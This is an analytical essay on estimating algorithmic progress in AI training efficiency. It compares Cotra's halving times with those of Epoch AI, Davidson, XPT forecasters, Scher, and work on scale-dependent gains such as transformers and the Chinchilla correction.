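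Epoch AI gave little justification for its values, though. It wrote only that the pace of progress might well differ meaningfully between computer vision and transformative models, and that it took the values from an internal poll. It published no argument for why the median should be below 1. Cotra had reasons for slowing the rate but no way to derive a number from them.

The starting rate was also less settled than the multiplier makes it look. The model's technical appendix uses a vision rate of 0.55 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.4. The 0.55 figure is probably left over from an earlier staff poll that Epoch AI said it had replaced, because its 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 exactly matches the poll's range. At 0.55, the median halving time for transformative models would be about ten months. With gains counted from 2020, the compute requirement in 2030 would be about a tenth of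 what it is at 0.4.

With its default settings, the whole model gives a median date of 2029, more than twenty years before Cotra's. The faster rate explains only part of the gap, because the compute requirement and the growth in spending also differ. Epoch AI cautioned that the output was an extrapolation and did not represent its authors' overall views.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson, who also led the work on compute-equivalent gain, was less interested in the date of transformative AI than in how quickly it would arrive once AI became economically important. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mostly measures this as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

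This target is more precise than a model that would transform the economy, but the rate is no easier to measure. Davidson noted that existing metrics mostly cover specific systems on narrow tasks, and knew of no straightforward way to measure the collective abilities of all AI systems across all cognitive tasks. Without such a measure, nobody can plot how much compute each additional percentage point of automation needed in past years.

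Like Cotra, Davidson used a rate well below the benchmark measurements. Astral Codex Ten puts algorithmic progress in both forecasts at about 30% a year, a halving time of about 2.6 years, and argues in hindsight that this was far too slow. Cotra's rate stays constant until the compute requirement nears its floor, but *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that algorithmic progress in Davidson's model depends on research spending. A rate that starts low can therefore rise later.

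### A forecasting tournament as a check

Another approach is to ask superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at forecasting before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One question asked how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. The superforecasters' median answers imply about a 13-fold improvement between those dates, which means the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years.

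Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put this figure into Cotra's model in place of her 2 to 3.5 years. The superforecasters seemed to expect faster progress than Cotra did, even though they were more conservative than she was about chip prices and spending. But Hadshar called the comparability of the two forecasts "particularly low". The superforecasters were predicting progress on one narrow benchmark over six years, while Cotra was predicting progress towards a transformative model between 2025 and 2100, with a different rate for each anchor. She had also already slowed the rate because she thought narrow benchmarks improve faster.

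It is fairer to compare the superforecasters' 1.6 years, or about 19 months, with the 16 months that Cotra started from. By that comparison, they expected progress on ImageNet to slow slightly. Their written reasoning fits this, since teams that extended the past trend ended up above the median, while the median and lower forecasts assumed that growth would slow.

Some of their reasons for expecting a slowdown have little to do with transformative AI. They thought researchers might stop working on the problem, leading researchers might aim for accuracy instead of efficiency, or there might be a hard limit on how little compute a strong image classifier needs. Any of these could slow progress on ImageNet while the compute requirement for a general system kept falling quickly, so even a perfect forecast of the benchmark would leave most of Cotra's question unanswered.

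Hadshar also tried to estimate the size of Cotra's adjustment in order to apply it to the tournament's figure. If Cotra's shortest halving time was about 14 months before the adjustment and 24 months after it, she had multiplied it by about 1.7. Multiplying the tournament's 1.6 years by 1.7 gives 2.72 years. The 14 months is Hadshar's guess, since Cotra never stated an unadjusted figure.

This adjustment barely changed the model's results. With the tournament's median inputs and no adjustment, the chance that someone could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2050 was about 20%, compared with about 46% for Cotra's own inputs. Most of that difference came from slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of compute. The floor on the compute requirement also limits the adjustment's effect. For the medium-horizon network, the requirement can fall at most a thousandfold, which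 takes about 16 years at a halving time of 1.6 years and 27 years at 2.72. With the tournament's inputs, the median date for transformative AI is around 2090, long after the requirement has reached its floor at either rate.

### How much the adjustments agree

When Cotra's rate for the medium-horizon network, Epoch AI's median and Hadshar's adjusted figure are put on the same footing, the adjustments look surprisingly similar:

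| Source | Halving time before adjustment | Halving time after adjustment | Change in rate | Medium-horizon requirement in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 16 months | 24 months | × 0.67 | 9.4 × 10^32 |
| Epoch AI | 9 months | 13.6 months | × 0.66 | 6.6 × 10^31 |
| Hadshar | 19 months | 33 months | × 0.59 | 2.3 × 10^33 |

The last column applies each adjusted rate to Cotra's 2020 requirement, again without a floor. Nobody chose these rates for that exact purpose, so the column is only an illustration.

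The agreement is not good evidence that two-thirds is the right multiplier. Hadshar's figure is a reconstruction of Cotra's, and Epoch AI's came from a poll of people who knew Cotra's report and described their own work as most similar to it. Cotra also uses multipliers as low as 0.38 for other anchors, without suggesting that progress on ImageNet transfers less well to the systems those anchors describe.

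The forecasters used similar multipliers, but their 2030 requirements in the table differ by a factor of about 35, mostly because they started from different measurements. Epoch AI slowed its rate by a third, and the result was still faster than the ImageNet rate that Cotra had thought too fast to use unadjusted. A forecaster who accepted all of Cotra's reasons for adjusting the rate could still get a much shorter halving time than hers by starting from a newer study.

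Cotra's reasons can support a slower rate, but they don't determine how much slower. To work that out, a forecaster would need to know what share of past savings carried over to other tasks and which of the abilities a transformative model needs was improving most slowly, and Cotra knew neither.

### The case for a faster rate

It is open to dispute whether Cotra's projected rate of decline is too fast or too slow. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, an early reader worried that the compute requirement might fall faster than projected. There are several reasons to think it might.

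One uses her point about direct optimisation against her. If progress is fast where many researchers can work on a problem directly, it should speed up for general systems as they become valuable products. A company that sells a general language model has a strong incentive to make the next one cheaper to train, and far more money to spend on it than academic groups had for ImageNet. Such a model is also a much closer proxy for a transformative one than an image classifier is. But this incentive wouldn't speed up progress on an ability that such companies neglect, so Cotra's concern about separate problems would remain.

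The ImageNet measurement also leaves out gains from post-training, which matter a great deal for general systems. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects estimates of software's share of AI progress. One figure on Epoch AI's website was 35%, while Anson Ho's informal estimate was about 50%, apparently because Ho included these gains. The author's own best guess was 55%, equivalent to a 6.3-fold gain in efficiency each year.

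A 6.3-fold yearly gain means a halving time of about four and a half months. Applied to the medium-horizon network from 2020, it would cut the requirement about a hundred-million-fold by 2030, to roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is three million times less than Cotra's two-year halving time gives. This is a very long extrapolation, because the estimate describes systems that developers had already built, and improvements made after training may not keep adding up at the same pace for a decade. Still, whether a forecaster adjusts the rate up or down can matter far more than whether they slow it by a third or by a half.

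The most radical argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. *Bio Anchors* (2022), an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, quotes an imaginary conversation in which he tests the model against the past. If compute requirements halve every two years, methods become about fifty times more efficient in a little over eleven years. Techniques from before deep learning should then have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power, but Yudkowsky plainly thought they couldn't have.

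According to the essay, the point is that Cotra allowed for normal scientific progress but not for paradigm shifts. This is a little unfair to her, since she did consider breakthroughs, though not as part of the halving time. If Yudkowsky is right about the old techniques, the compute needed for the abilities of 2021 fell far more than fiftyfold, and a rate based on scores that older systems could already reach would miss most of the fall. The same would be true of transformative AI only if it also depended on a change as large as the arrival of deep learning. The argument also doesn't provide a replacement rate, because nobody has run the old techniques at close to the scale needed to find out how much compute they would have taken.

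## When no system has yet reached the target

The ImageNet measurement compares systems that all reached AlexNet's score. Forecasters have no such systems to compare for a transformative model, so Cotra's forecast has to start from an estimate of the compute that 2020 methods would have needed to train one, at a scale far beyond anything anyone had tried.

### A starting point that nobody can observe

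Nobody could check this starting figure in 2020, and probably nobody ever will. By the time a developer can afford 10^31 FLOP, it will have better methods and no reason to spend the money on old ones.

Even training a transformative model wouldn't show how far the compute requirement had already fallen. Suppose a company trains one in 2035 with 10^30 FLOP. The requirement in 2035 is then at most 10^30 FLOP, but the requirement in 2020 is as uncertain as before, and so is the fall between the two years. Researchers could directly measure only falls after 2035.

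It is also unclear what "the methods of 2020" should include, since a group with 10^34 FLOP available would not just run GPT-3's code on more machines. Cotra explained what she meant in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique of her report. She imagines a team of good researchers, about as large as the one behind AlphaGo, who start work in a given year and have roughly two to five years. They can buy unlimited hardware at that year's prices, with a budget that may exceed all the money in the world. The compute requirement is the amount they would buy under the cheapest plan they could devise. Cotra called this definition convoluted, but it was the best she had found in about ten hours of thinking.

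This definition lets the team keep inventing things for several years. That makes the scenario more sensible, but it also makes the compute requirement harder to estimate, because the forecaster has to guess what the team would invent.

The usual substitute for an observation is a scaling law. Researchers train a series of small models by the same method with different amounts of compute, fit a curve to the results and extend it. The curve is often a power law:

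e = a × C^(−b)

Here e is the model's remaining error, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that the researchers estimate. To divide the error by k, a developer has to multiply compute by k^(1/b). If b is 0.05, halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If b is really 0.045, it takes about five million times as much. For a fourfold reduction in error, the same small mistake in b changes the compute estimate more than twentyfold. These values are only illustrative, but extrapolations to a transformative model span at least as large a reduction in error.

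A scaling law also relates compute to error on a test, and nobody knows how low that error must be for a model to transform the economy. Cotra avoided this problem by basing the model's size on the brain. Her starting figure therefore depends on extrapolating a curve to estimate the amount of training, and on a guess that a network of that size would be capable enough.

### Catching up and getting there first

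The same difficulty affects the rate of progress. *Catch-up progress* is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some system already has, while *frontier progress* is what better methods contribute to capabilities that no system has had. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly distinguishes needing less compute for a fixed capability from getting more capability from a fixed amount of compute.

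Catch-up progress is fairly easy to measure from release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure, because expressing it as a multiple of compute requires knowing how much compute older methods would have needed to reach the same score. If someone had already used the older methods to reach that score, comparing the two systems would measure catch-up progress instead.

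The right rate to use depends on the question. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for the fall in required compute. It warns that small, unmonitored computing clusters might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Frontier progress determines when the first such model is built, and catch-up progress determines how soon after that other developers can train one.

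### Scher's estimate of catch-up progress

The figure of 60 comes from the study with that number in its title, which Aaron Scher published in December 2025 for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. Scher set thresholds five points apart on the index and, for each one, picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. The yearly fall is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of those models' compute over time.

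| Index threshold | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26-fold |
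| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 6-fold |

The median slope is 16-fold a year, or a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the slopes using subjective weights, with zero weight on the top three thresholds, and got 57-fold a year, or a halving time of about two months. Both rates are far above the roughly 3-fold a year that Ho and colleagues found, although their study covered an earlier period and only pretraining.

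No one could keep up the pace measured at the threshold of 45 for a year. Grok 3 reached that threshold first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 used much more compute than the score required, not because methods improved tenfold in a week. Without this threshold, the weighted average would be about 25-fold.

Scher checked the trend against two models from one developer. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and scored higher, a fall in training compute of about 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and by Scher's estimate it cost about ten times as much to run on the index's tests, so higher running costs offset some of the saving in training. The longer reasoning can't explain the whole saving,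 because the two models were also very close in ability before post-training.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the results depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. Catching up with an inefficient leader is easy, so Shah wanted separate estimates for catching up with these models and with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that the claim had been wrong, but thought this was still a large change from dropping two models.

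Shah also doubted any method whose results ranged from almost no progress to 19,000-fold a year, or to more than 10^16-fold when the data included Grok 4. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in the particular number, but noted that even the lower end of the range was mostly above 3-fold. Like Scher, I think the table is poor evidence for 60-fold but decent evidence against 3-fold.

Shah's remaining objections were about the scores. Developers may train newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, test questions may leak into training data, and later models are more likely to reason before answering. Scher accepted the first two as important limitations but replied that reasoning is a better method, just as the transformer was, so the measurement should include it. Shah answered that training compute used to be a good proxy for the resources a capability required, but stops being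 one when more of the computation happens after training.

By the end, Scher and Shah disagreed about very little. Shah agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index after training on an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later, the model reaching 65 with the least training compute would use 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall.

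### Why the two rates can differ

Followers have advantages that the leader lacks. They know the capability is possible, they often know roughly how the leader achieved it, and they can distil the leader's model, as DistilBERT was distilled from BERT.

Distillation can keep lowering the cost of catching up even if the technique never improves. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that distillation is the main reason running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. A commenter objected that distillation should give a single jump, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that if one developer distils an older leading model into a 100-billion-parameter model, and another distils a newer, better one into a 40-billion-parameter model, the two small models may score the same because the second had a better teacher. If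 the better teacher came from a larger training budget, spending at the frontier appears in the catch-up figures as an efficiency gain.

Frontier progress could still be the faster of the two. If returns to compute diminish steeply at the frontier, a developer using old methods would need vastly more compute for even a small improvement, so a new method that achieves the same improvement with little extra compute is equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. Grace's satisfiability problem followed this pattern, with a far larger gain when it first became solvable than in the years afterwards. Scher thought returns clearly diminish for pretraining loss but was unsure how strongly they diminish for practical tasks.

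A catch-up rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate Cotra needed, and using it in her formula gives strange results. At 60-fold a year with no floor, the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have fallen to GPT-3's training compute by mid-2026.

### Compute at the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues used their fit to compare progress at the frontier with progress below it. At the frontier, they compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest group of releases, with GPT-4.5, the best in the latest. Below the frontier, they compared the first model to score 15% on MMLU-Pro with the smallest later model to do so. In their fit, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)).

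| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and the growth in compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and used it inefficiently by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute and 88% of GPT-4.5's. For the small models, by contrast, compute fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own methods made up for the loss in about equal parts.

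This doesn't show that methods improved slowly at the frontier. The shared gain is the same in both columns because the fit assigns every model in a period the same multiplier, which reaches 7.5-fold by the end. Compute dominates the first column because compute budgets grew by much more than 7.5-fold. The split also assumes that a developer using the methods of early 2023 could have trained with as much compute as GPT-4.5 and seen the usual improvement from it.

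The return on extra compute may well be lower for large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79. By their formula, shared progress is then equivalent to about a 51-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 61 models, but it is what one would expect if better methods matter more where extra compute helps less.

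There are two other reasons for caution. First, the compute figures for large proprietary models such as GPT-4.5 are outside estimates, although compute remained the main source of frontier progress when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. Second, they excluded ten reasoning models because their data did not cover the compute such models use while answering. When they added these models back, frontier progress appeared to depend less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor.

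### When no amount of compute would have been enough

This assumes that the old methods would eventually have reached the target. Yudkowsky thought that they often wouldn't have. He tested Cotra's halving times against the past, and two of the past cases were Go and GPT-2. If the halving times were right, the techniques of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, and a design from before the transformer could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute.

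In 2006, researchers could not train networks with many layers, and making networks wider instead didn't help much. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 models. Its developers had no standard way to get a better result by putting the same compute into one larger model.

One commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gave a cleaner example, a comparison of old and new chess programs. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less compute than the actual winner. No comparable figure exists for the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs basically can't reach it with any amount of compute. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that every algorithm has a range over which more compute helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range. If so, a multiplier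 measured within the old range leaves out the most important part of the improvement.

Yudkowsky expected the same of the methods of 2020. He thought that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would probably level off not far beyond GPT-3, and that the first artificial general intelligence would come from a different approach, which would use compute differently and might not consist entirely of neural networks. If GPT levels off, the 2020 requirement is far higher than Cotra estimated, or infinite, but the later requirement may be far lower if a better approach arrives. In the dialogue, his imaginary opponent complains that he can't call her estimate both unreliable as an upper limit and predictably too high, and he admits that the complaint is partly fair. He then separates the two claims, saying that the biological estimate carries little information and that he has other reasons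 for expecting an earlier date.

Cotra's definition answers part of the objection, because it gives a hypothetical 2006 team several years and a huge budget to discover what was missing. She thought such teams could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, but she wasn't sure of the ratios. She also argued that a different route to transformative AI would not necessarily invalidate the forecast, because once developers can afford one route, somebody will probably take it or a cheaper one. This argument works only if the route whose compute she estimated would succeed, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would.

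A broader reply is that compute can replace any idea. The 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors* points out that a computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, so a new idea only makes an already possible task more efficient. The essay acknowledges that this argument is weak, comparing it to a Victorian scientist's claim that one could reach space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it. A multiplier for Go exists in this sense, but it is too large for any forecaster to use.

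Still, some large conceptual changes fit the framework. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. They could quantify this gain because LSTMs also improve with more compute, though more slowly than transformers.

Byrnes lists changes to language models that he doesn't think anyone can really express as efficiency gains. They include training on people's judgements of a model's answers, reasoning at length before answering, handling images, and using software tools. He puts techniques for working with long texts in a separate category. The original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but unless the text was fairly short, it needed so much memory that the chips did almost no useful work. Later designs removed much of this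 obstacle. Byrnes thinks these designs were probably very important, but doesn't know how to quantify their effect.

One commenter replied that several items on the list do count as efficiency, because a small model with the extra training can match a much larger one without it. That is true for tasks the larger model can do. But the same commenter said that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had made advanced mathematics possible, which was far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Nobody knows how large a model would have to be to do the same work without such training, or whether any size would be enough.

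Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective sides with Cotra, arguing that progress since 2020 has remained measurable in effective compute and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. It finds one break in the trends after Cotra's forecast. The length of the tasks that models could complete started to grow faster around 2024, when developers began having models use more compute to reason before answering. According to the essay, this change is too small to count as a paradigm shift, and Cotra wasn't trying to forecast task length.

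The record since 2020 is good evidence against the prediction that GPT's descendants would soon stop improving, although developers changed their methods and nobody has trained the original design at anything close to the scale of a brain. It is weaker evidence that a compute multiplier describes all of the progress. A fitted curve will assign a multiplier to any improvement, whether or not the old method could have achieved it with more compute. If a transformative model still needs an advance that more compute can't replace, a forecaster has to estimate separately when someone will make that advance, because a halving time doesn't predict it.

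## Whether a gain measured at small scale holds at large scale

A newer method's advantage over an older one can depend on how much compute both use, even if the older one keeps improving with more compute. The ImageNet comparison measured the gain at the scale of AlexNet, which took on the order of 10^17 FLOP to train. Cotra's central estimates for a transformative model start at 10^31 FLOP, so the gain would have to stay the same over 14 orders of magnitude to apply to such a model.

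### Parallel and diverging curves

If a method's error follows a power law in training compute, plotting error against compute on a log-log graph gives a straight line that slopes downwards. If a new method needs a fifth as much compute as an old one to reach any given error, its line is parallel to the old one and further to the left. A forecaster who describes progress with a single multiplier assumes that the lines are parallel.

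If the new method's line is steeper, the gap between the lines widens as compute grows. Suppose the old method has error A × C^(−a) after C FLOP of training, and the new method has error B × X^(−b) after X FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is C/X at the point where the two errors are equal. Written in terms of the old method's compute, it is

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

When a and b are equal, the exponent of C is zero, so f is constant. When b is larger than a, f grows with C.

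Developers who have already switched spend X, not C, so for them it is more useful to write the same gain in terms of X:

C/X = (A/B)^(1/a) × X^(b/a − 1)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.07, the gain grows as C^0.29, or equivalently as X^0.4. The second exponent is larger because C must grow faster than X to keep the errors equal. Each tenfold increase in X, the new method's compute, therefore makes its advantage about 2.5 times as large.

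### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real methods behave like this. They first tried to identify which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because every version could reach it.

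| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of signals inside the network | Post-RMSNorm | Pre-RMSNorm | 1.87 |
| Rule for adjusting parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Representation of word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Function applied within each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Several | Several | under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and their combined effect is less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to older versions. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, not 21.7 times as multiplication would suggest. They compare this to putting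 a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. An old component tested alone in a modern design it wasn't built for looks worse than it was, which makes its replacement look better.

The size of the shortfall depends on how one analyzes the experiment. Using individual training curves instead of fitted ones gives 2.7 for the first comparison and 5.9 for the second, both still well below the products.

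Three changes that they didn't test would multiply the gain further, according to published estimates: by about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. That brings the total to about 76, and 22,000 is 290 times that.

### Two changes that gain from scale

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes up to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs up to 20.5 million. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running memory, while a transformer can process a whole passage at once. They estimated that no model could get its loss below 1.9, because text is never fully predictable, so they subtracted 1.9 from each loss and fitted power laws to the rest.

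The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as its compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a remaining loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, and the choice between SGD and AdamW also made little difference to the exponent. The newer components made the transformer somewhat more efficient, but most of the growth with scale came from replacing the LSTM.

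The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla result was right and derived a formula for the compute that the older rule wastes:

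| Compute under the older rule (FLOP) | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^25 | about 46 |

Someone comparing the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would have found no difference. However, these are the gains for a developer who had followed the older rule exactly, and it isn't clear how many did.

Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. At that budget, switching from LSTMs to transformers increases compute efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The two scale-dependent changes, the transformer switch and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. Earlier versions had larger totals. The abstract in the programme of ICML, the machine-learning conference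 where the work was presented in 2026, gives 6,930-fold, and some commentary quotes more than 20,000-fold for the compute budgets of 2025.

The largest experimental runs used less than about 10^18 FLOP, so reaching the 2023 total means extending the fitted curves by more than four orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve has to be extended much further, because the fits imply that an LSTM would need about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 1,300 times as much compute, to match a retro transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is around eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run used.

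A small error in slope greatly changes the total when it is extrapolated that far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings at each size might make the LSTM curve steeper. The two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the progress in every version of this test, and I trust that finding much more than the 3,360-fold figure.

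### Progress without a new method

Suppose every developer switches to a better method in year zero and nobody invents anything afterwards. The new method starts with a tenfold advantage, which grows as X^0.4, and training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use.

| Years after the switch | Compute per training run, relative to year zero | Gain over the old method |
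|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 18 |
| 5 | 1,160 | 170 |
| 10 | 1.3 million | 2,800 |

Measured against the old method, efficiency grows by a factor of 4.1^0.4, or about 1.76, each year. The compute required therefore halves about every 15 months, slightly faster than the ImageNet rate, even though no one has a new idea during the decade. This apparent progress would end if compute budgets stopped growing.

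The measured rate of efficiency gain depends on the *reference algorithm*, the method we compare newer models with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers with growing compute budgets. These models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so relative to those the growth rate is 0%.

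The problem doesn't arise if the score stays fixed. In the example, matching a year-zero model in year ten would take the same compute as in year zero. The ImageNet study avoids this false progress because it held the score at AlexNet's level. A study that follows the best models as their scores improve may not avoid it.

### How much of the eight-month figure is an artefact

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Ho and colleagues' halving time of about eight months comes mostly from this effect. Suppose transformers were N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. An analyst using LSTMs as the reference would find another tenfold gain over those seven years, or about 39% a year, even if nobody had changed the transformer. Byrnes thinks improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and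 the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

As a rough check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that came seven years after GPT-2 and matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about a 600th of the cost. Byrnes splits this 600-fold reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware, and 5 for better learning algorithms. Growing budgets can't inflate the figure because the target is fixed at GPT-2's performance. However, the split is guesswork, and Byrnes reports having no experience of training language models.

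One commenter doubted that this mistake affects the 2024 study, since its data contain models of many sizes from each year after 2018. If later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should have shown no progress. This is right in principle, but the study's main formula uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so it can't represent a steeper curve for transformers. If transformers improve faster with scale than the formula allows, and the larger ones mostly came later, the extra improvement can appear in the fit as progress over time.

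If the switch to transformers had produced most of the eight-month rate, excluding transformers should have slowed it, but the study's test of this was too imprecise to tell. Ho and colleagues listed the dependence of innovations on model scale among the study's limitations. A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, shares this limitation. It notes that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21 but, lacking data, assumes they don't.

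In Epoch AI's February 2026 survey, Anson Ho largely accepts the criticism. Ho thinks many of the efficiency gains in earlier estimates may have come from scaling up a handful of innovations, and that almost all of those estimates were therefore misleading. But Ho doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper that involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", since the difference in slope might change with scale. Models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

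Another set of experiments supports part of each explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) retrained public model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. Upgrading both together improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, about half the growth rate in Ho and colleagues' estimate.

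That would be expected if many gains appear only at larger scales, which Patel and Han give as one reason for the difference. Other reasons are that they didn't test improvements in splitting text into units or the use of synthetic data, and that a different set of benchmarks might have rewarded the newer datasets more or less. Their gain from using the improvements together also compounds to about 15-fold over six years, far less than the roughly 44-fold they would get by multiplying the separate gains, as in the work on LSTMs.

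### Methods that need scale and methods that lose from it

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations into two groups. A *compute-independent* innovation gives a similar gain at small and large scale, while a *compute-dependent* one does little or even harm at small scale and gives a worthwhile gain only when developers use much more compute. From published results, they estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, and classify both as compute-dependent. Layer normalisation and rotary position encoding, which they consider compute-independent, give gains of about 1.7-fold each.

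They then trained a small language model based on GPT-2 at two sizes, making one change at a time, and counted how many training steps each version needed to match the unmodified model.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
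| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
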